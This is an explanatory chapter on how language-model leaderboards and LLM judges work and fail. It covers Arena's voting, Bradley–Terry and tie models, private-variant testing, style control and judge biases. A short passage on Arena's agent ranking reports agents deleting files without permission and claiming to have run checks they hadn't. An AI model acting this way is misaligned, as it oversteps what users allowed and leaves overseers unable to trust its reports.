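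At the top of the ranking, the gaps are often too small to matter. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4 in the week to 6 September 2026. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of decisive votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points, so the leader's true share could be anywhere from 49.4% to 51.2%. Detecting a two-point advantage with 80% power would take about 240,000 decisive head-to-head votes, but the two models had fewer than 100,000 votes combined against all opponents.

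Arena now shows such uncertainty as a range of ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512, and five other models in the top ten had intervals extending above 1502, so its range ran from first to at least sixth.

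### Adding ties to the model

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so analysts must drop ties, count them as half wins or extend the model.

In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a threshold, so that a voter calls a tie unless one answer seems better by a large enough margin:

P(i wins) = π(i) / (π(i) + θ × π(j))

The larger θ is, the more ties there are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to 1960, when Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model. Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives ties their own share of the probability:

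win : tie : loss = π(i) : ν × √(π(i) × π(j)) : π(j)

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both make ties most likely between equally strong systems. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that, of the two, only the Davidson model keeps the odds of winning rather than losing equal to the ratio of the systems' strengths.

The method of handling ties changes the scores. For Apple's text result of 45.6% wins, 31.1% ties and 23.3% losses, Davidson's model gives a gap of 117 Elo points, the same as dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's model gives 88 points, and counting each tie as half a win gives 79. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same method.

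A tie model can also predict how often people will see no difference. If Apple's next model improved by the same amount again, Davidson's model predicts that it would beat the 2025 version in 57% of comparisons, tie in 28% and lose in 15%. This assumes that the tie parameter stays the same, which is doubtful because Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

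### What a single scale hides

A single score per model works least well for the comparison developers often care about most, between a new version and the old one. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern across 1.8 million votes. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company.

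A likely explanation is that closely related models share most of their strengths and quirks, so the vote depends on the few details where they differ. The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. If they count as half wins, the factor for versions falls to 1.19. Correcting for the effect barely changed the ranking, but a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

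A single scale also cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even if every user is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each model then beats the next in the cycle by two to one, but Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Such a cycle appeared among three weak models in early Chatbot Arena votes, according to *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), although one model still beat all the others. Cycles seem to matter little in human votes overall, since Bakshi and colleagues report that statistical models that allow cycles predict new votes almost no better than those that don't. Cycles also occur with LLM judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that they can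 make a ranking depend on which model serves as the common opponent. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting a Bradley–Terry model reduced the problem.

Differences between tasks have a larger effect on the rankings. In the September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1 was three points behind Fable 5 on Arena's overall ranking but 133 points ahead on its ranking for building web pages. A three-point gap implies an almost even split of decisive votes, while a 133-point lead implies that Fable 5.1 would win 68% of them.

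An overall score therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If a model wins 70% of coding comparisons and 40% of writing comparisons, it wins 55% overall when the two are equally common and 46% when writing makes up 80% of the prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) showed that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to redundant prompts and proposed a game-theoretic method that is not. A simpler option is for a company to weight each type of task by its share of real use and also report the results for each type separately.

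Groups of voters disagree too. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Since participants chose their own topics, some of the difference may reflect what each age group talked about. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so small changes in score could move them several places.

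Moondra and colleagues argue that disagreement between language groups makes Arena's overall ranking "largely misleading". They point out that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But the same figure would arise without any such groups if one model in each pair won 64% of the votes, because the 36% it lost would cancel an equal number of wins. Their better evidence is that separate rankings for each language fit the votes more closely than the overall ranking. This result also needs careful interpretation, because they fitted rankings of up to 52 models to groups with as few as 50 votes, and small samples can produce extreme scores by chance.

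The same problem is worse for individual users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings were computed with Elo and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Both methods used the same votes, so much of the difference must come from the method. When each person casts few votes, a model that won its only comparison can get an enormous Bradley–Terry score, while a single Elo update changes its score only slightly. Users probably do have different favourites, but identifying them takes far more votes per person.

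## How far can rankings from public voting be trusted?

The best-known rankings of language models come from votes by anyone who visits a website. Arena, the largest such site, began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became LMArena in 2024 and Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Arena combines the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model.

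By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because many visitors chat with a single model and have nothing to compare.

When the project became a company in April 2025, LMArena promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". That September it began selling detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 this service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Some of its customers develop the models it ranks. That doesn't show that the rankings favour them, but it is a good reason to look closely at the site's rules.

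### Voters who ask their own questions

Arena's great strength is that its voters judge responses to their own prompts, so they don't have to guess what the writer wanted. Its video ranking used to include votes from other people, but since March 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

Voting on Arena still differs from using an assistant at home or at work. Some visitors come to test the models and have no use for the answer. Arena limits how many votes it counts on each very common prompt, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to identify the model, which account for less than 4% of votes. Voters, like other users, can miss false statements, and in July 2026 Arena added a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

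Another recent change brings the votes closer to ordinary use. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and since May these votes have counted towards the rankings. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, and they follow an earlier conversation. But Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, perhaps because an answer in a familiar style seems to fit better. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

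### Private tests and selected scores

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the results before anyone else. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 on the site between January and March 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena, and the paper discloses this.

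Testing many variants and publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are identical. Each score contains some random error, and the highest score probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the standard error of each score is 10 points, the winner's score will be too high by the following amounts on average:

| Identical variants tested | Average exaggeration of the best score |
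|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is what lets a developer pick a lucky score. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the roughly 34 points noise could easily produce, so the first version may really have been more popular.

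The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes, which is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 14 points.

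New votes after the release gradually correct this kind of error. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 will roughly halve the error. But a developer that tests 27 different variants can also find the one that Arena's voters actually prefer, and that variant will keep its advantage as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but it benefits users only if they want the same things as Arena's voters.

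A score can also mislead when the model being ranked differs from the one released to the public. Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, which surprised people because they had not found it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Even if the votes were sincere, they were of little use for judging the model people were actually using.

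Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time per developer. Arena still allows several variants, subject to its capacity, and shares their results only with the developer. A reader therefore can't tell whether a new model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

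### Unequal access to data

Private tests also give developers data. When a model answers through its developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small developer.

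LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, and criticised the researchers' figure of about 9% for leaving out models such as Llama. Most of the gap comes from how each side defines "open". The 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones brings the researchers' total to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This need not distort the scores, because LMArena gives less weight to pairs that appear often, but it gives large developers more prompts to learn from.

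Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data is by training versions of a model on the same total amount of data but with different shares from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-like prompts where an LLM judges the answers. Improvement on other tasks was limited. LMArena pointed out that no people voted in this test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained on Arena itself. But it suggests that a developer can improve a model on Arena-style prompts without improving it much on other work.

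The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model can make comparisons with it less reliable, because its score then reflects the prompts and opponents of an earlier period. If visitors later ask harder questions, nobody can tell how well the old model would have answered them. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires.

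### How few votes can change the leader

Even without private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking's leader. Because trying every combination would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to check that the order had changed.

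Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved a preview version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of a later preview. The removed votes were one loss to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th.

Unexpected defeats have a large effect because each vote pulls on a model's score according to

pull = result − predicted chance of winning

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If a model had a 95% chance of winning and lost, the pull is −0.95. A loss to an equal opponent pulls by only −0.5. A single visitor with unusual taste, or one who clicked the wrong button, can therefore do more damage to a strong model by voting for a weak one than by voting for a close rival.

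The researchers repeated the test on other rankings and on two sports:

| Ranking | Who judged | Removals that changed the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena prompts | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
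| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, and a confidence interval would show something similar. But Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which one model was the clear leader even after allowing for uncertainty, and removing a small share of the votes still ended its sole lead.

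They suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was more stable because experts judged the answers and the questions were designed to separate the models. But MT-bench had only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the gaps between models are wide, so the table can't show how much the experts helped. It also doesn't show that human votes are more fragile than an LLM judge's, since the LLM judge's ranking was more stable than the human one on Chatbot Arena prompts but less stable on MT-bench.

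Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat than a few odd votes. Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred dishonest votes could significantly change the top of a ranking based on 1.7 million votes. Another group found in 2025 that an attacker could accurately recognise which model had written an answer, so hiding the models' names is not enough protection. Careless voters can also affect rankings. In a case study by Zhao and colleagues (2025), replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

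Logins, limits on how often people can vote, and checks for suspicious voters make manipulation harder. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It has not published how many dishonest votes this filter catches, and a careful attacker would try to vote like an ordinary user. The filter may also remove votes from honest people with unusual preferences. A company choosing between models whose scores are a few points apart should treat them as tied and test both on its own prompts.

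### Is style a bias?

Some models may win votes because their answers are longer or look tidier. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j) + γ × z))

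where s is each model's score after the correction, γ (gamma) is the strength of voters' preference for length, and

z = (length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for much more between short answers than between long ones. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, z is 0.33, while for answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is 0.02. The full version adds similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. The method estimates the models' scores and the effects of style together from the same votes.

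Suppose γ for length is 0.5, and two equally good models write answers of 600 and 200 tokens. Then z is 0.5, and the longer answer gets an advantage of 0.25, or about 43 Elo points, so it would win 56% of decisive votes. Style control attributes this advantage to length and gives the two models the same score.

When Li and colleagues applied the correction to real votes, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

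The preference for longer replies is partly a bias, because some of it comes from the test format. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, longer replies had a much bigger advantage when people compared chatbots side by side than when they saw one at a time.

But style is also part of what people want. Headings make a long answer easier to search, and numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. Longer answers also often contain more useful content. If one answer to a maths problem shows its working and another gives only the result, voters may prefer the first because they can check it. Style control may then attribute that preference to length rather than to the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they hoped to run randomised trials, which could test the same content at different lengths.

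The correction also applies one average style preference to many kinds of prompts. A longer answer may help someone learning to program but annoy someone who wants the time in Tokyo. When Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search ranking, it went back to showing uncorrected scores there by default while it studied the difference.

The corrected ranking is more useful to a developer who can easily change the length of a model's answers, because it estimates which model would win if both wrote in a similar style. Someone choosing a finished chatbot has to accept its style, so the uncorrected ranking is closer to what they need, though it probably exaggerates the value of length. A large difference between a model's positions in the two rankings is a good reason to try shorter answers with real users.

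### Choosing the voters

Style control adjusts for the style of the answers, but it doesn't change who votes. Arena's visitors choose to come to a site about AI, so they may not want the same things from an assistant as most users do. Other platforms recruit their voters. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It uses votes from Scale's network of contributors and offers separate rankings for groups such as people of a particular age, country or profession. Many of these contributors are paid to evaluate or train AI, so they are not typical users either. Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models it evaluates, bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025.

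For HUMAINE, a project from the research recruitment company Prolific, Petrova and colleagues recruited participants from 22 demographic groups and weighted their votes to match census figures. Suppose 60% of a site's voters are under 35, compared with 30% of the population, and a model wins 70% of votes from younger people and 45% from older ones. Its unweighted win rate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60%. Weighting by population shares lowers this to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5%, which puts the model only slightly ahead.

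Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that researchers record. If people who enjoy testing chatbots prefer longer answers than other people their age do, a result weighted by age will still be wrong. Census data is also the wrong target for many products. For example, a company that makes a tool for accountants should match its voters to accountants. Paid participants may also have to invent questions, which loses some of the advantage of first-party votes.

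Yupp let anyone compare models and rewarded feedback with credits that users could exchange for money. Payment can attract people who would not otherwise vote, but it also gives them a reason to vote without reading the responses. Yupp closed in March 2026, less than a year after its public launch.

### From votes to agent sessions

Voting between two answers also works poorly for agents, whose work may take dozens of steps. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking that doesn't rely on side-by-side votes. Visitors give one agent a task, such as building a website or analysing a file, and Arena randomly chooses the model that runs it. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and users downloaded more than 50,000 results.

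The first version of the ranking used five signals. Three came from users' reactions: whether they clicked to approve the result, whether they praised or complained about it, and whether they accepted the agent's response to a correction. The other two recorded how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. For each signal, the basic calculation is

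effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across a standard mix of models

If users approved 64% of tasks with one model and 58% across the mix of models, that model's effect would be 6 percentage points. Because Arena assigns models at random, differences between users should even out over many sessions, as they do in an A/B test. Arena averages each model's effects on the separate signals to produce the overall ranking.

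A good result is hard to define, and a model can move up or down the ranking because Arena changed its definitions. The original score for handling corrections looked only at what an agent did after a user corrected it, so an agent that made many mistakes had more chances to earn credit than one that got everything right the first time, which earned none. Arena changed this score in September 2026 to include every reply it could judge. In October it fixed a similar flaw in the score for failed commands and began using an LLM judge to identify those failures. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena reorganised the ranking around six indexes in November and dropped the signal for nonexistent tools.

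Users' reactions also miss problems that users don't notice. In October 2026 Arena published a separate index of alignment, or how well agents act as people intend, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. In those sessions, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't, and a user who believes such a claim may well click "approve".

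## How closely do LLM judges agree with human raters?

LLM judges often agree with human raters on some tasks and rarely on others. Agreement can be measured by how often the judge picks the same answer as a person, or by whether its verdicts rank the models in the same order as human verdicts do. Even on a single task, a judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

### Prompting and running a judge

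The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt containing the user's question, both answers and instructions for comparing them. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where advertisements should appear in chatbots' answers and includes the full judge prompt. The judge receives the conversation and two versions of an answer that differ only in where the advertisement is. For each of six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly and which it prefers overall, it answers "A", "B" or "Tie" and gives a reason in under 15 words. A program reads only the choices and rejects incomplete replies.

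LLM judges don't always follow instructions about when to call a tie. The judges were told to call one whenever they were uncertain, but GPT-5.4 did so in fewer than 1% of its verdicts on overall preference. Across the six questions, it called a tie on fewer than 4% of the items that the human rater had called a tie.

The prompt in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tells the judge to score both answers on every criterion before choosing one, and not to let the order of the answers affect its scores. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero so that the same prompt should produce the same verdict each time. Because the instruction about order may not work, developers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

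Developers who run an LLM judge on each pair of responses in both orders then have to combine the two verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same model in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the results from the two orders instead. Suppose a new model wins in both orders on 50 of 100 prompts, loses in both on 30, and wins in one order and loses in the other on 20. Its win rate is 60% if the developer averages the results or counts each tie as half a win, but 62.5% if the developer drops the ties.

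A judge can also score one answer at a time. With 50 models, this takes 50 scores per prompt instead of 1,225 pairwise comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge.

For questions with a correct answer, the developer can add a reference solution to the judge's prompt. In a small test with ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. It could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but the answers it was judging misled it. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6. Asking it to solve the problem separately and then adding its solution to the judging prompt reduced them to 3. Current models are far better at maths, but a reference solution is still useful for problems that are hard for the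 judge.

### From MT-Bench to automated rankings

Zheng and colleagues' study did much to establish LLM judges as a substitute for human raters. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers. The table shows how often they agreed on the first part of each question, with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties.

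| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only where both chose a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The 85% figure that people usually remember leaves out 36% of the comparisons, and it depends on which models were compared. Agreement was about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates, which are the pairs developers mostly need help with, and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

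When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its reasoning. People called its judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed. But people can also be persuaded to accept a verdict, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggested, so their willingness to change is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

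The study also compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors. GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time with ties included, and 87% of the time when both chose a winner. No other people judged those pairs of responses, so the result doesn't show whether another person would have matched the visitors more often than GPT-4 did.

Two later tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used LLM judges to rank models, and their developers checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena's. Both tests save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, so ranking 50 models, including the anchor, takes only 49 comparisons per prompt.

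Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 anchors on Arena-Hard and found that a poor one could dramatically reduce the correlation with human rankings. This could happen if the anchor beats every other model on nearly every prompt, because the results would then contain little information about which of the others is best.

AlpacaEval's original ranking also rewarded long answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which uses a statistical model to estimate what each win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. This brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

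### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked LLM judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30.0% of the time. Claude-v1 was consistent only 23.8% of the time and favoured the first answer 75.0% of the time. Renaming the assistants raised Claude's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its bias came from the label "Assistant A".

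Newer judges still have this problem. *CodeHOI* (2026), a study of AI-written animations of hands handling objects, tested four recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5. Swapping the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences. In LLMAdBench, where the two versions were nearly identical, swapping changed an average of 31.4% of preferences across eight judges. On overall preference, six of the eight leaned towards the version shown second, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the one shown first.

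GPT-5.4 didn't clearly favour either position, but swapping the order of the versions changed 13% of its overall preferences when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 23% when it didn't. A judge can therefore be unreliable on close pairs even if it has no position bias. Running both orders stops position bias from helping either model, but it can't make an unstable verdict informative.

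Length bias is harder to correct because length is sometimes useful. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length without new information by taking 23 answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers to the originals, while GPT-4 preferred two.

A developer can correct for length with the same method as Arena's style control. But if users also like longer answers, the correction may move a judge further from their preferences. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared users and judges on reports that AI agents had written about the users' own data. Users chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the average judge, so correcting for page count would have moved these judges further from the users' preferences.

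Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of the effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* showed, in an experiment with medical questions, that hiding the models' names does little to help. It is better to use a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison. If that is impossible, the developer can add a term to the ranking formula for answers from the judge's own model family.

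### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 70% of prompts, B to C on 70%, and A to C on 84%. One LLM judge reverses 30% of people's verdicts at random. Another always matches people's verdicts on A versus B, but a bias toward C's style makes it wrongly give C the win in 30% of C's comparisons.

| Winner and opponent | People | Judge with random errors | Judge biased towards C |
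|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| B over C | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| A over C | 84% | 64% | 54% |
| Agreement with people on single pairs | – | 70% | 80% |

The judge with random errors makes the models look more alike but ranks them in the same order as people do. The biased judge agrees with people more often but wrongly puts C ahead of B. The rank correlation with people, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, is 1 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second.

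Using more prompts makes a judge's ranking more reliable when its errors are random, since they average out. More prompts don't correct a systematic error, and they make the resulting ranking look more certain. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* argues that more data can also make a ranking "more confidently wrong" when the method combines several judges but ignores the differences between them.

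Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that even a weak judge can produce a good ranking of models. They took five tests with known answers, including school maths and graduate-level science, and removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Between 10 and 27 models answered each test. A small judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without seeing the solutions and picked the one it was more confident in. These choices were used to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each model. On four of the five tests, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the models' true accuracy, and 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

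The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where 20% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Comparing two answers still worked better than having the same judge mark each one correct or incorrect, which put 38.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. A weak judge often can't grade a single answer reliably, but it can still pick which of two answers looks more likely to be right.

The high correlation is surprising because both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 60% of the comparisons. The more accurate model tended to win those comparisons too. Remeli and Hardt found that repetition after the final answer made the judge more likely to choose an answer. Correcting for style and self-preference had little effect on the rankings. But a developer who knew about the effect of repetition could train a model to exploit it, so the result may not hold for models trained to score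 well with the judge.

The study also left out models less than one percentage point apart in accuracy, but the researchers found that this made little difference. More importantly, it compared the judge with answer keys, not human raters. Its results support using LLM judges to find the more accurate model, which may not be the one people like best.

In a study of health advice in Indian languages, LLM judges ranked models roughly as human raters did but agreed with them very poorly on individual answers. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions about matters such as diabetes and childbirth. Three models answered the questions. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the answers, as did 23 native speakers, about half of whom had also written questions.

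The LLM judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. The judges gave almost everything high marks, while people's scores varied much more. Even so, the average scores from people and judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 usually first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last. When comparing answers side by side, people preferred Qwen3, but GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M also put Qwen3 first when judging answers that included its own, so judges don't always favour themselves.

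Some of the poor agreement may come from noise in the human ratings. If a single rating had the reliability of 0.30 that Müller and colleagues found for film conversations, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only √0.30, or about 0.55. This limit is rough because the two tasks differ, but the observed correlation of 0.13 is far below it.

A similar order is also weak evidence when there are only three models, because only six orders are possible, and it is weaker still with two. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compared two systems for explaining medical results. Four LLM judges and two human evaluators all favoured the new system, which the two people chose in 66.7% and 68.3% of comparisons. This supports the new system, but the judges could have favoured it overall and still disagreed with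 the people on many individual answers.

DSArena shows that rankings can also differ considerably. Its users upload their own data, ask for an analysis and choose between two complete reports without knowing which models produced them. Sun and colleagues gave 500 of these pairs to three LLM judges and asked them to vote in the same format:

| Judge | Agreement with users on single pairs | Rank correlation with users |
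|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The judges agreed with users about equally often, but some judges' rankings of the 12 models were closer to the users' ranking than others. Noise probably lowered all three correlations, since each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 pairs on average. Even so, a judge with 67% agreement may put a company's models in the wrong order.

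### Why agreement depends on the task

DSArena's judges also differed from users in consistent ways. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges were more likely than users to choose the analysis in which the agent had made more tool calls, and in their explanations they put more weight on validation and statistical support. The size of users' preference for figures is uncertain, because across all 2,038 votes on the site, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time. The difference between 69.7% and 57.2% is too large to be chance, so the two analyses probably counted different kinds of pairs.

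In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report between 68% and 78% of the time, while users chose it 40.5% of the time. This shows that the judges and users either applied different criteria to the reports or detected different things in them. It doesn't show that the judges were better at finding errors, because the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct.

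Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues measured how much agreement varies between tasks. Their study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (2024), introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgments covering more than 70,000 items. They had 11 language models rate the same items, using the human raters' original instructions where available. The table shows some of GPT-4o's correlations with people's combined ratings and, for comparison, how closely a single person's ratings matched the combined ones.

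| What the raters judged | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
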